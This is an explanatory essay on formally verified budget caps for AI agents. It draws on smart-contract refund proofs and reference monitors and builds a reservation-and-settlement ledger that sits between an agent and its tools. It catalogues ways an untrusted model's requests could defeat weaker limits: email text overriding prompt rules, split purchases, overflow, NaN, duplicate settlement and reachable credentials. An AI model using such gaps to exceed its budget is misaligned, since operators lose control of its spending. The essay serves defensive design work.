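# Verified budget caps for AI agents: how far a smart-contract refund proof carries over

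## Smart contracts, AI agents and the code between an agent and its tools

A verified budget cap is a spending limit with a mathematical proof that no sequence of requests can push the total past a fixed amount. Programmers already have proofs close to this for smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. In *Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad*, Ukhanov (2025) proved that when a sale of digital tokens reaches its ceiling and part of a buyer's money has to go back, the refund never exceeds what the buyer put in. AI agents now spend money too, and their operators would like an equally firm limit on how much an agent spends, how many records it reads or how many actions it takes. Whether they can have one depends largely on ordinary software between the agent and its tools.

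### Programs that strangers can call

A blockchain is a shared database that many independent computers keep in agreement. A smart contract is a program in that database, with functions such as "deposit" or "withdraw" that anyone with an account can call. No person reviews a call before it runs, so any payment the code permits goes through.

Contract programmers therefore assume that their callers are hostile. Consensys' *Blockchain Properties*, a guide to programming on the Ethereum blockchain, tells them to expect malicious calls to public functions, in any order. Most callers are harmless, but a single attacker can exploit a flaw. Ukhanov points out that much of this code can't be changed after release, and that a flaw in it can pay an attacker immediately and irreversibly. So programmers can't rely on guesses about what callers will probably do, and have to reason about how the code responds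 to any possible call.

### Invariants, preconditions and postconditions

Take a function that withdraws an amount `x` from an account. In Dafny, the programming language that Ukhanov used, it looks like this:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, x: int) returns (newBalance: int)
  requires 0 <= x <= balance
  ensures newBalance == balance - x
  ensures newBalance >= 0
{
  newBalance := balance - x;
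}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before anyone calls the function. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the function guarantees when it returns. An invariant is a statement about the program's state that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. Here the invariant is that the balance is never negative. An account that opens at zero satisfies it, and no withdrawal breaks it.

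Dafny translates the code and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, typically a program named Z3. For the last postcondition the formula is

$$\forall\, b, x \in \mathbb{Z}: \quad 0 \le x \le b \;\Rightarrow\; b - x \ge 0.$$

The solver uses algebra, rather than trying values one at a time, to show that no pair of integers makes the left side true and the right side false. Without the requirement that `x` be at most the balance, the solver quickly finds such a pair, for example a balance of 5 and a withdrawal of 8, so Dafny rejects the function. The proof covers every withdrawal that meets the precondition, whereas ordinary tests would cover only the few that somebody thought to try.

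Dafny's proof covers only what the annotations state, though. If the programmer keeps the upper limit on `x` but forgets the lower one, Dafny still accepts the function, because the new balance cannot be negative. But a caller can now withdraw −100, which adds 100 to their balance.

Preconditions also need care because Dafny checks them only for calls made from verified code. Outside callers on a blockchain can pass any value, so the outermost function has to take any `x`, test it with an ordinary `if`, and reject bad values before `Withdraw` runs. A proof about a program that the public can call has to start from that outermost function.

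### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model itself only produces text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the loop in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a tool's name with some arguments.
3. The application runs its own code with those arguments.
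4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model gives a final answer or makes more calls.

A shop might give its customer-service assistant a tool that refunds lost orders, like one of OpenAI's example tools. A customer complains, and the model outputs a call such as `issue_refund`, with order 1182 and 40 dollars as its arguments. Money moves only when the shop's code reads those arguments and contacts the payment company. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

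A limit can be enforced after the model requests an action and before the action is carried out. The *wrapper* is the non-learned code at that point, which receives each request from the model and decides whether to carry it out. Its *rules* are the explicit, human-readable conditions it checks. A proof cannot rely on the model's own way of choosing its next request, which researchers call its learned policy, because that policy came out of training and has no formal specification.

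*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional distributed systems, where programmers fix in advance which part of the code calls which. An agent's user states a goal, and the agent picks operations as it goes, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. An email from a customer can change what it does next. For the wrapper, the model is therefore like a stranger calling a smart contract, because it may send any request, in any order. This is the right assumption even if the model isn't malicious, and a proof that covers every possible request holds regardless of why the model makes a particular one.

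Real interfaces differ slightly from the five steps in two ways. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a single response contains several calls, so requests can arrive together. Calls to some tools also never pass through the application's code. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, where one request from the application can set off several searches before any response comes back. The shop's wrapper can leave such a tool switched off, but once the tool is on, the wrapper can't block individual searches within a request.

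The shop can also simplify the wrapper by giving the model fewer arguments to choose. OpenAI recommends that code fill in any argument the application already knows. In its example, a `submit_refund` function has no parameters, and the application supplies the order number. The refund amount could come from the order database in the same way.

### The reference monitor

The wrapper applies an old idea to AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user who was authorised to use the machine and could write and run programs on it. As a defence, the report proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

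Anderson made three demands of any such mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are certain to be complete.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a supervisor program handled input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the supervisor counts as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big for anyone to examine completely, and people testing its defences had already broken in several times. Anderson concluded from the demand for constant checking that any programs allowed to skip the check are part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two demands themselves. The same rule applies if the shop adds a "trusted" helper that pays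 out refunds without going through the wrapper.

Anderson also distinguished between proving that the model of a system, its abstract design, is secure and demonstrating that the system as built matches that design. The concept excluded, among other things, the identification of users, physical security and faulty hardware. The *trusted base* is today's usual name for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct.

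In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version built at Google DeepMind for agents that run commands on a computer. They treat the model as untrusted and let an adversary pick any command. Their monitor uses Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a refused action provably leaves the monitor's security state unchanged. They can also prove that a given set of rules maintains an invariant over action sequences of any length. The trusted base is still long, and includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing of system calls, the network proxy, the component that infers what a command did, and Lean's own proof checker and compiler. Tether tracks sensitive data rather than spending, but a budget cap needs much the same structure.

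### Asking, alerting and refusing

Suppose the shop wants the assistant's refunds to total at most 500 dollars a day. The easiest way is to write that limit in the prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prompt rules meet none of Anderson's three demands. The model may not follow the rule. The rule also reaches the model in the same input as the customer's email, so text in the email can override it. And nobody can verify the rule, because its effect depends on a neural network. It may well help on an ordinary day, but a proof can't rely on it.

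A budget alert runs outside the model, so an email cannot override it, but it can arrive late. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that their costs may pass the threshold before any notice goes out. An agent that spends 2 dollars a minute would spend 1,440 dollars in twelve hours. Customers can attach an automatic action to the threshold, such as barring the account from creating further resources, but that action can also come late because it relies on the same delayed figures.

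Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses new use of a service, such as the Gemini API, when its estimated cost exceeds the month's budget. Requests already in progress run to completion, and Google bills for any excess that builds up before the cost figures catch up. Google suggests setting the budget slightly below the real limit. With a budget of $B$, a spending rate of $r$ and a reporting delay of $L$, the bill can reach roughly $B + rL$, plus the cost of requests still in progress. This is far better than an email alert the next morning, but the cap still takes effect only after the budget is exceeded, and the overshoot grows with the agent's spending rate.

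A refusal before the action works differently. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the cycle. The monitor holds the tool call $t$ and computes the state that would follow from the current state $s$:

$$s' = \Delta(s, t).$$

If $s'$ breaks a rule, the monitor discards it, the tool never runs, and the model receives a message explaining the refusal. Otherwise the tool runs and $s'$ becomes the current state. In the shop, the state is the day's total so far. If that total is 480 dollars and a request for 40 arrives, the projected total is 520, so the request never reaches the payment company. Li and colleagues want the same for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. They note that existing tools can detect an agent that is overusing resources but don't stop it. They call for a token budget that halts the task before it drains the account.

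### The argument in five premises

A few more terms make the claim exact. A *charge* is the amount of budget that one action uses up, whether in money, tokens, records or a simple count of actions. The *ledger* is the wrapper's record of what the agent has spent, what the wrapper has set aside for actions in progress, and what remains. A *cumulative cap* limits the sum of charges over many calls, where an ordinary limit applies to one call at a time. The case for a verified cap then runs as follows:

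1. The ledger invariant holds for every possible request. Whatever the model emits, the amounts in the ledger add up to no more than the cap.
2. The ledger never understates a charge. Where the wrapper cannot know the cost beforehand, it makes a *reservation*, an amount large enough to cover the most the action can cost. Afterwards comes *settlement*: the wrapper replaces the reservation with the actual charge and returns the unused part to the budget.
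3. Concurrency and failure do not corrupt the ledger. Simultaneous requests, crashes and repeated attempts leave it correct.
4. Every relevant action passes through the wrapper, and no other route exists. Security engineers call this condition *complete mediation*.
5. The deployed code matches the proof.

Therefore total charges never exceed the cap.

The arithmetic is short. Let $B$ be the cap, $c_i$ the true charge for the $i$-th action and $\hat{c}_i$ the amount in the ledger for it. The invariant gives $\sum \hat{c}_i \le B$. If the ledger never understates a charge, then $c_i \le \hat{c}_i$ for each action, and so

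$$\sum_i c_i \;\le\; \sum_i \hat{c}_i \;\le\; B.$$

With complete mediation, the first sum includes everything the agent did, not just the actions the wrapper intercepted. The premises about concurrency and deployed code are needed to apply the formula to a running machine.

Only the invariant is something a tool like Dafny can prove more or less by itself. The rest involves bills, networks and people, and the token sale had some of the same problems. Ukhanov verified a model written in Dafny, but the blockchain runs a separate program in Rust, which a human expert must compare with the model by hand. The model also leaves out the delayed messages that contracts send each other. Agents add further problems, and Zhou and Zhang describe retries that repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, and helper agents that carry on after the main agent has changed its plan. They also mention Bounded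 Agents, a system that keeps budgets for agents. Its guarantee assumes that it admits requests one at a time.

The contract has a clear advantage on complete mediation, because it holds the money and only its own functions can pay it out. The shop's money is in a bank account that anyone with the right password can reach, including the assistant if somebody leaves the password in a file it can read.

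Even if all five premises hold, the proof shows only that total refunds stay within the cap. With a 500-dollar cap, the assistant could still send 40 dollars each to twelve people who never ordered anything, and the ledger would correctly show 480 dollars. The proof doesn't establish whether total refunds are the right thing to limit.

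## What the refund proof establishes

Ukhanov's proof concerns a launchpad, a contract through which a project sells a new token to the public. The launchpad supports two kinds of sale. In a price-discovery sale, buyers divide a set number of tokens in proportion to their contributions, so no deposit is too large. In a fixed-price sale, the project sets a price and a maximum number of tokens, so a deposit can go past that maximum. The refund theorem covers what the contract gives back when this happens.

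### How a deposit becomes a refund

The price is a fraction: every $d$ coins buy $s$ tokens. The contract works in whole numbers and rounds every division down, so a payment of $w$ coins converts into

$$C(w) = \left\lfloor \frac{w \cdot s}{d} \right\rfloor$$

tokens, and $n$ tokens convert back into

$$R(n) = \left\lfloor \frac{n \cdot d}{s} \right\rfloor$$

coins.

The project can also offer a bonus during set periods, when the contract counts a deposit as larger than it is. With a 10% bonus, a deposit of 100 coins counts as 110. Ukhanov calls this a discount, although the price stays the same. $W(a)$ is the value of a deposit $a$ with the bonus added, and $O$ is the reverse calculation, which removes the bonus. Outside the bonus periods, both leave the amount unchanged.

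Suppose the contract has already sold $S$ tokens out of a maximum of $K$, and a deposit of $a$ coins arrives. The contract computes $w = W(a)$ and checks whether $S + C(w)$ is greater than $K$. If it isn't, the buyer gets all $C(w)$ tokens and the contract keeps the whole deposit. If it is, the buyer gets the $K - S$ tokens that are left, and the contract converts the excess back into coins:

$$e = S + C(w) - K, \qquad \text{refund} = O(R(e)).$$

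Suppose the price is 3 coins for 2 tokens, so $d = 3$ and $s = 2$. A buyer deposits 100 coins with no bonus when only 50 tokens are left. The deposit converts to $\lfloor 200/3 \rfloor = 66$ tokens, which is 16 too many. Those 16 convert back to $\lfloor 48/2 \rfloor = 24$ coins, so the contract refunds 24 and keeps 76. Fifty tokens should cost 75 coins, so rounding costs the buyer one coin.

### Why the refund cannot exceed the deposit

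Solvers such as Z3 handle addition and comparison well, but they often need help when a program multiplies or divides one variable by another. The launchpad does this constantly. Ukhanov therefore builds the proof from the bottom up, in five layers:

1. general facts about multiplying and dividing whole numbers;
2. conversion between coins and tokens, and the bonus arithmetic;
3. the sale's settings and the record of each buyer's investment;
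4. complete operations, such as deposits, withdrawals and the release of tokens after the sale;
5. the contract as a whole, with its stored data and its status.

Each layer uses the results below it without proving them again. The refund theorem belongs to the layer of complete operations, and it combines four lemmas, which are small theorems proved for use in larger ones:

1. Converting fewer tokens back never gives more coins. The excess is part of what the deposit bought, so $R(e) \le R(C(w))$.
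2. Converting coins to tokens and back never gives more coins than at the start, so $R(C(w)) \le w$.
3. Taking the bonus off a smaller amount never leaves a larger one. Since $R(e) \le w$, it follows that $O(R(e)) \le O(w)$.
4. Adding the bonus and taking it off again never gives more than the original deposit, so $O(W(a)) \le a$.

Together they give

$$\text{refund} = O(R(e)) \;\le\; O(w) = O(W(a)) \;\le\; a.$$

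In the example, the deposit was 100 coins, all 66 tokens would convert to 99 coins, and the 16 excess tokens convert to 24. With a 10% bonus, the same deposit would count as 110 coins and convert to 73 tokens. The 23 excess tokens would be worth 34 coins, and removing the bonus would leave a refund of 30.

Ukhanov also proves a limit on how much a round trip can lose to rounding. Each division leaves a remainder. Call the first one $r_1$ and the second $r_2$:

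$$w \cdot s = C(w) \cdot d + r_1, \qquad C(w) \cdot d = R(C(w)) \cdot s + r_2.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\bigl(w - R(C(w))\bigr) \cdot s = r_1 + r_2 < d + s,$$

because a remainder is always smaller than the number one divides by. In the example, 100 coins become 66 tokens, which convert back to 99 coins. The loss is 1 coin, and multiplying by $s = 2$ gives 2. The remainders are 2 and 0, which also add up to 2, well below the limit of 5. For the bonus, the round trip loses at most one coin.

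The theorem assumes that the excess is no larger than the number of tokens the deposit bought, which is true only if the sale hadn't already passed its maximum. If a bug elsewhere had let the contract sell 50 tokens too many, the same deposit of 100 coins would produce an excess of 116 tokens and a refund of 174 coins. So even the bound on a single refund depends on what earlier calls did to the contract's records.

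### A bound on one calculation

The refund theorem is a postcondition. For every valid price, bonus and deposit, the refund is at most the deposit in the same call. This isn't an invariant, because an invariant has to be about data the contract stores, which is all that one call passes on to the next. The theorem also doesn't limit how many refunds the contract pays.

Adding up the bound over $n$ deposits gives only

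$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{refund}_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i.$$

The right-hand side grows with every deposit, so the bound isn't a fixed cap. That's fine for a token sale, because each refund comes out of money that arrived in the same call, but no money arrives with an AI agent's request. If the shop's wrapper checks only that no refund exceeds the order's price, the assistant can still refund every order the shop has ever taken, or refund one order several times.

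The theorem also protects only one side, because a contract that kept every deposit and refunded nothing would satisfy it. Ukhanov proves separately that the amounts kept and refunded add up to the deposit, but this follows directly from the code, which computes the amount kept by subtracting the refund from the deposit. The buyer's protection comes mostly from the refund formula.

The maximum on tokens sold is a separate result, closer to a spending budget. The contract keeps a running total $S$ and checks each deposit against $K$ before accepting it. If the deposit fits, the new total is at most $K$, and if it doesn't, the contract sets the total to exactly $K$. This can be extended by hand to a whole fixed-price sale, because the total starts at zero, no deposit takes it past $K$, and withdrawals only lower it. But Ukhanov's invariant for the whole contract covers only the sale's settings,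 not the running total. For example, it requires that the start date come before the end date and that bonus periods not overlap.

The results about the contract's status are narrower than they may sound. The status can be "ongoing", "success", "failed" or "locked", among others, and the contract works it out from the clock and its stored data. Ukhanov proves that a successful sale stays successful:

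$$t_1 \le t_2 \;\wedge\; \text{IsSuccess}(\Sigma, t_1) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{IsSuccess}(\Sigma, t_2).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the contract's stored data, which is the same on both sides; only the time changes. The lemma therefore covers waiting, but a call that changes the data in the meantime needs a separate argument. The model specifies each kind of call, including when it may happen and how it updates the totals, but those specifications again describe one call at a time.

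Suppose the buyer in the example gets 24 coins back, and an administrator later locks the sale, which allows withdrawals. A fixed-price withdrawal then returns the 76 coins on the buyer's record and sets the record to zero, so the buyer has paid in 100 coins and received 100. The accounting is right, but the refund theorem covers only the 24-coin refund. Proving that no buyer can take out more than they put in, whatever the order of calls, requires an invariant that ties each buyer's record to everything they have paid and received.

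Besides delayed messages and a machine-checked match with the Rust program, Ukhanov lists five more things that the verification leaves out:

- gas, the fee for computation, which can run out during a call;
- reentrancy, where outside code calls the contract again before an earlier call has finished;
- a global invariant that holds after any sequence of transactions;
- liveness, for example that buyers can always eventually withdraw what they are owed;
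- fidelity, meaning that the balances in the contract's records equal the assets it really holds.

### Induction over calls

Other researchers have proved refund properties that hold over any sequence of calls. Sergey, Kumar and Hobor (2018), in *SCILLA*, did so for a crowdfunding contract written in Scilla, their language for smart contracts. Backers donate with the `Donate` function until a deadline. If the donations reach a goal, the project's owner collects them with `GetFunds`. Otherwise, each backer can get their donation back with `Claim`. The researchers translated the contract by hand into Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

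In the refund proof, a *schedule* is a list of any number of messages. Each message has a sender, an amount of money and a function name, and the schedule also records the blockchain's state when each message arrives. A property is *safe* if it is true before and after every step of every schedule. Anyone may send any message at any point, so a safe property also holds against an attacker who knows the code and plans many calls ahead.

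Nobody can check infinitely many schedules one by one, but induction on their length makes the job finite. Let $\sigma_0$ be the contract's initial state, and let $\text{step}(\sigma, m)$ be its state after it handles message $m$ in state $\sigma$. To show that a property $I$ is safe, it's enough to prove two things:

$$I(\sigma_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall \sigma, m: \; I(\sigma) \Rightarrow I(\text{step}(\sigma, m)).$$

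The property is true at the start. If it's true after $n$ messages, then by the second statement it's also true after $n + 1$, so it's true after any number of messages. Proving it therefore takes one check of the initial state and one check for each function.

The first property that Sergey and colleagues prove is that, until the owner has collected the money, the contract's balance is at least the sum of all recorded donations. The cases are short:

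- At the start there are no donations, so the sum is zero.
- When `Donate` accepts a donation, the balance and the sum rise by the same amount.
- When `Claim` pays a backer, it deletes that backer's record, so both fall by the same amount.
- When `GetFunds` pays the owner, it marks the campaign as funded, and from then on the property requires nothing.

The Coq proof, which takes fewer than 50 lines, shows that the contract can cover all outstanding refunds together. A limit on each refund wouldn't guarantee this. Suppose one backer donates 30 coins, another donates 70, and a programmer forgets to make `Claim` delete the donation record. After the campaign fails, the first backer could claim 30 coins three times. Each payment would equal that backer's donation, so a rule that no refund exceeds the deposit would allow all three. The invariant fails at the first claim because the contract then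 holds 70 coins while its records still show 100.

Two more theorems complete the guarantee. Under the first, the contract keeps a backer's record as long as that backer sends no further message. Under the second, if the deadline has passed, the owner hasn't collected, and the balance is below the goal, any backer with a recorded donation can send a message that makes the contract pay back exactly that amount. The second theorem covers a single step, like Ukhanov's launchpad theorem, but it guarantees the backer a payment, while Ukhanov's only limits one.

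Even a proof over all schedules establishes only the properties stated in its theorems. In the Coq model, the contract rejects a donation that arrives after the deadline but keeps the money. Suppose the goal is 1,000 coins and backers have given 900. The owner could send 100 coins late, which would raise the balance to the goal, block any further refunds, and let the owner collect all 1,000. None of the three theorems rules this out, because the refund guarantee applies only while the balance is below the goal. Sergey and colleagues caution that their proofs don't make the contract free of bugs. Their model also leaves out gas and reentrancy.

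### When every function is correct and the money still goes

Checking each function against its own specification can miss a theft that takes two calls. *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a bank account. Its `transfer` function moves 100 from the account if the caller supplies the right password, and otherwise does nothing. In a bad version of the program, a second function, `set`, lets anyone replace the password. An attacker can set a new password and use it to transfer the money. Both functions meet their specifications, and the specification of `transfer` is the same as in the safe version.

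The researchers therefore specify the account's behaviour over time. Its balance must never fall in the future unless somebody outside the program has access to the password now. The bad version breaks this rule because an attacker who doesn't know the password can still take the money. A version of `set` that requires the old password satisfies the rule.

Such a rule has to hold for any of the infinitely many programs an outsider might write. Mackay and colleagues reduce this to a finite problem in four stages. They first show that only the bank's own functions can change the balance or the password, or give outsiders access to the password. They then work out what must be true before each function can have any of these effects. From these results they derive what a single step of outside code can do, and then they combine steps into sequences of any length. For the safe version, they reason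 backwards from the theft. If the balance fell, somebody called `transfer` with the current password. Either that was the original password, or somebody had changed it earlier, and the first change required the original. The bank's functions never reveal a password, so an outsider must have had access to the original from the beginning.

They checked this proof in Coq, for programs that make no calls to outside code. They also used their notation to write down refund properties for a crowdsale, a fundraising contract with a goal and a closing time, and for the escrow contract that holds its investors' money:

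- A refund lowers the escrow's balance by the amount that the investor had deposited.
- Until the sale succeeds, the escrow holds enough to cover all deposits.
- Nobody can claim a refund after a withdrawal, or make a withdrawal after a refund.
- Once the sale has reached its goal, nobody can claim a refund.

The rules about withdrawals and the goal depend on what happened in earlier calls, so they can't be expressed by comparing one refund with one deposit. Mackay and colleagues state these four properties but don't prove them; their Coq proofs cover the bank account. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) verifies a two-contract crowdsale application, including an invariant that involves both contracts. It checks each contract separately, using a description of the other contract's interface instead of that contract's code.

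## Turning a bound on one refund into a cap on total spending

A limit on an agent's total spending has to be an invariant, like the one for the crowdfunding contract. It also involves a refund like the launchpad's, because at settlement the wrapper returns any part of a reservation that the action didn't use.

Suppose the shop's assistant can also book couriers to collect returned goods. The final price depends on the parcels' weight, but the courier company quotes a maximum in advance. The wrapper reserves the maximum, lets the booking go ahead, and replaces the reservation with the final price when the bill arrives. A reliable maximum is harder to find for some other kinds of call, but the ledger works the same way for all of them.

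### The ledger

The ledger stores the cap $B$, the total $S$ of all settled charges, and the total $R$ of all open reservations. (The letters no longer refer to tokens and prices.) It also has a table, `open`, with the number and amount of each open reservation. The invariant is

$$S + R \le B.$$

Three operations are enough:

```
start:  S := 0;  R := 0;  open := {}

reserve(r):                        // before the action
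  if r is not a whole number:          refuse
  if r < 1 or r > B - S - R:           refuse
  id := a number never used before
  open[id] := r
  R := R + r
  return id                        // the action may now run

settle(id, c):                     // after the action; c is the charge
  if id is not in open:                refuse
  r := open[id]
  if c is not a whole number:          refuse
  if c < 0 or c > r:                   refuse, and raise an alarm
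  remove id from open
  R := R - r
  S := S + c
  return r - c                     // this much is free again

refuse:                            // end here; S, R and open stay as they are
```

The model never calls these operations. The wrapper works out `r` from the model's request, and it calls `settle` when the bill comes in.

With a cap of 500 dollars, a short run could go like this:

| Step | $S$ | $R$ | Still free |
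|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Reserve 200 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Settle at 150 | 150 | 0 | 350 |
| Reserve 300 | 150 | 300 | 50 |
| Request for 60: refused | 150 | 300 | 50 |

The wrapper rejects the last request, for 60 dollars, although the agent has spent only 150. The open booking could still cost 300, so approving the request could bring the total to 510, which is over the cap of 500. If the booking later settles at 280, 70 dollars become free and a new request for 60 will succeed.

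The proof is an induction over operations. At the start both totals are zero, so the invariant is true for any cap that isn't negative. Suppose it is true before some operation. `reserve` gets past its checks only if $r \le B - S - R$, which rearranges to $S + (R + r) \le B$, the invariant for the new state. `settle` produces

$$(S + c) + (R - r) = S + R - (r - c) \le S + R \le B,$$

because $c$ is at most $r$. A refusal changes nothing. The invariant is therefore true after any number of operations in any order.

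The amount that `settle` returns is $r - c$, and since $0 \le c \le r$,

$$0 \le r - c \le r.$$

This is the refund theorem with the reservation in place of the deposit. The proof here takes only one subtraction and a check on $c$. Ukhanov needed four lemmas because the launchpad's refund passes through two currency conversions and a bonus.

### Settling only once

The inequality $S + R \le B$ does not by itself stop the agent from spending more than the cap. Suppose a faulty bill gives a charge of −50 on a reservation of 200, and `settle` does not check for negative charges. The ledger returns 250, and $S$ falls by 50. The sum $S + R$ is still below the cap, but the agent can now spend 550 dollars.

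Settling one reservation twice has a similar effect. Suppose reservations of 200 and 300 are open under the cap of 500, and the first settles at 150, which leaves 50 free. If the courier company then sent the same bill again and the wrapper processed it, $S$ would rise to 300 and $R$ would fall to 100, leaving 100 free. The agent could reserve and spend that 100, and if the second booking cost its full 300, total spending would be 550. The duplicate settlement returns the same unused 50 dollars a second time, just as a crowdfunding contract can pay the same claim again if it doesn't delete the donation record after the first payment.

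A solver that checks only the inequality would miss both faults, so the invariant has to say what the totals mean:

$$R = \sum_{i \in \text{open}} r_i, \qquad S = \sum_{j \in \text{settled}} c_j, \qquad r_i \ge 1, \quad c_j \ge 0, \qquad S + R \le B.$$

Each action appears in exactly one of the two sums. `reserve` adds an entry to the first sum, and `settle` moves it to the second. The wrapper refuses a repeated bill because the table no longer has an entry for it. Reservation numbers must never be reused, or a late duplicate bill could settle another action's reservation.

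*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gets a similar protection from the programming language. In Khan's Rust library, spending uses up the budget value and produces a new, smaller one with a receipt for the later refund. The compiler rejects any program that reuses the old value. Khan wrote nine small programs that each misuse a budget, and the compiler rejected all nine. The cap itself still relies on ordinary arithmetic while the program runs.

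Khan states the guarantee as total charges being at most total reservations, and total reservations being at most the cap. When unused money goes back into the budget, this holds only if reservations are counted net of the money returned. Under a $500 cap, an agent that reserves $200, settles at $150 and then reserves $350 has reserved $550 in total, although it can't spend more than $500.

Khan's experiments also show why the reservation has to come before the call. In one test, which ran model calls in a loop with a two-cent cap, five other set-ups went over the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. Some of the five limit the number of steps instead of the cost. The others add up the cost after each call returns, so they let one call too many through. The 30 runs were almost identical, so they are little more evidence than one run per set-up, but Khan's library also stayed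 within its caps in another 160 runs, which were more varied. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well when it used the same cost estimates, so the library stayed under the cap because of the check before each call, not because of Rust.

### Any request, in any order

The proof does not depend on how the model behaves. The starting case uses two zeros and a cap the shop has chosen. The `reserve` case uses a comparison the wrapper has just made, and the `settle` case uses the table and the check on $c$. The proof holds for every whole number $r$ in every state the ledger can reach, regardless of where a request came from, why the model made it or how likely it was.

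A model could therefore read the wrapper's code, watch the remaining balance and split a large purchase into hundreds of small ones, and its total spending would still stay within the cap. Splitting does defeat a limit on single calls. The shop can also switch to a newer model without redoing the proof. But it has to make sure that the model can't write to the ledger or supply the final charge, and that the wrapper finishes each operation before starting the next.

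A running system already uses a proof of this kind. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) put a program written in Lean between an agent and its tools. They assume the agent may deliberately propose forbidden calls but cannot change the rules or approve its own actions. The program counts how often the agent uses each permission, and an induction over the admitted calls shows that no counter passes its quota. The program charges each use against its quota before the tool runs and keeps the charge even if the tool fails, so it has nothing to settle afterward.

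These quotas don't cap the total, as Shivakumar and colleagues point out. An agent with ten permissions and a quota of five on each can make fifty calls. The example in Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, has the same limitation. If the cap is 100 dollars, an agent can still spend 5,000 dollars in a day by paying fifty people. Capping total spending requires every charge to use the same pair of totals, $S$ and $R$.

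### From preconditions to run-time checks

An obvious objection to reusing a proof like Ukhanov's for an agent is that the refund lemma has preconditions, such as that the deposit and both sides of the price are positive, and a language model can't be relied on to meet them. If `reserve` carried the line `requires 1 <= r <= B - S - R`, Dafny would accept it, but the first oversized request would run the code under conditions that the proof doesn't cover.

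As with `Withdraw`, the remedy is to turn every precondition into a check that the program makes for itself. In the usual notation, $\{P\}\; f\; \{Q\}$ means that if $P$ is true before $f$ runs, $Q$ is true afterwards. With $I$ for the ledger invariant,

$$\{I \wedge P\}\; f\; \{I\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \{I\}\; \textbf{if } P \textbf{ then } f \textbf{ else } \text{refuse}\; \{I\}.$$

The precondition on the right no longer includes $P$, the caller's duty. It contains only $I$, which the wrapper itself maintains. The step is valid only if a refusal changes nothing. The crowdfunding contract failed this condition because it rejected late donations but kept the money.

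The remedy also needs conditions that a program can evaluate. A program can compare stored numbers to check whether a request fits the remaining budget, but the argument must assume that the reservation will cover the courier's eventual charge, because that charge isn't yet known. Ray makes a related distinction between rules about data, such as a cap on transfers, and rules about meaning, such as a ban on emailing personal information, which only a fallible judge can apply.

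The checks also have to be present in the program that runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for agents, reports an enforcement defect in its own software that no operator could have seen from outside. According to the paper, only the question "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" would have revealed the defect, and nobody asked it until after the paper's results had been proved. The shop's programmers can ask it about every `if` in the ledger, and some awkward inputs make good tests.

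The check that `r` is at least 1 rules out negative requests. Without it, a request for −100 dollars would add 100 dollars to the budget, just as the withdrawal of −100 added 100 to the caller's balance.

A very large request can pass the check if the code adds before it compares. Suppose `reserve` tests whether `S + R + r` is greater than `B`, the ledger holds 450 dollars of charges and reservations, and the request is for 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest signed 64-bit integer. In many languages the sum wraps around to a huge negative number, which is less than the budget of 500, so the request passes. The test `r > B - S - R` is safe because the invariant keeps the right-hand side between zero and $B$. Either version could be proved correct in Dafny, whose integers have no upper limit, so the fault would appear only after somebody translated the code into a language with fixed-size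 integers. Khan's library uses a subtraction that fails instead of wrapping around, and its guarantee assumes that every budget is below $2^{63}$ units.

The model produces text, so an amount can also be missing, misspelt or not a number. Floating-point numbers include a special value called NaN, for "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. In a program that stores money this way, `reserve` would accept NaN without the whole-number check, because the tests for an amount below 1 and for one above the remaining budget would both be false. $R$ would then become NaN too, and `reserve` would not reject any later request for being too large.

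Two programs can read the same well-formed amount differently. A wrapper might read "1,000" as 1 and forward the original text to a payment company that reads it as a thousand. The wrapper should therefore build the payment from the number it checked. Agenra's agents refer to stored values by name, and the monitor checks the values themselves, so an agent can't show it one value and send another. However, the code that translates requests for the monitor is unverified and is part of the trusted base.

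### Rounding

A correct check can still count the wrong amount. Suppose each call costs 0.4 cents and the ledger keeps whole cents. If the wrapper rounds down or to the nearest cent, it records every charge as zero, so the ledger still shows no spending after a million calls that cost 4,000 dollars in total.

Rounding down is safe for the launchpad's refunds because the contract pays them out, but a wrapper that rounded charges down would undercount spending. Ukhanov's limit on rounding losses doesn't cap the total undercount, because it covers only one conversion there and back. If rounding down undercounts each call by less than one unit, $n$ calls can undercount spending by almost $n$ units, and no fixed number bounds that total for every $n$.

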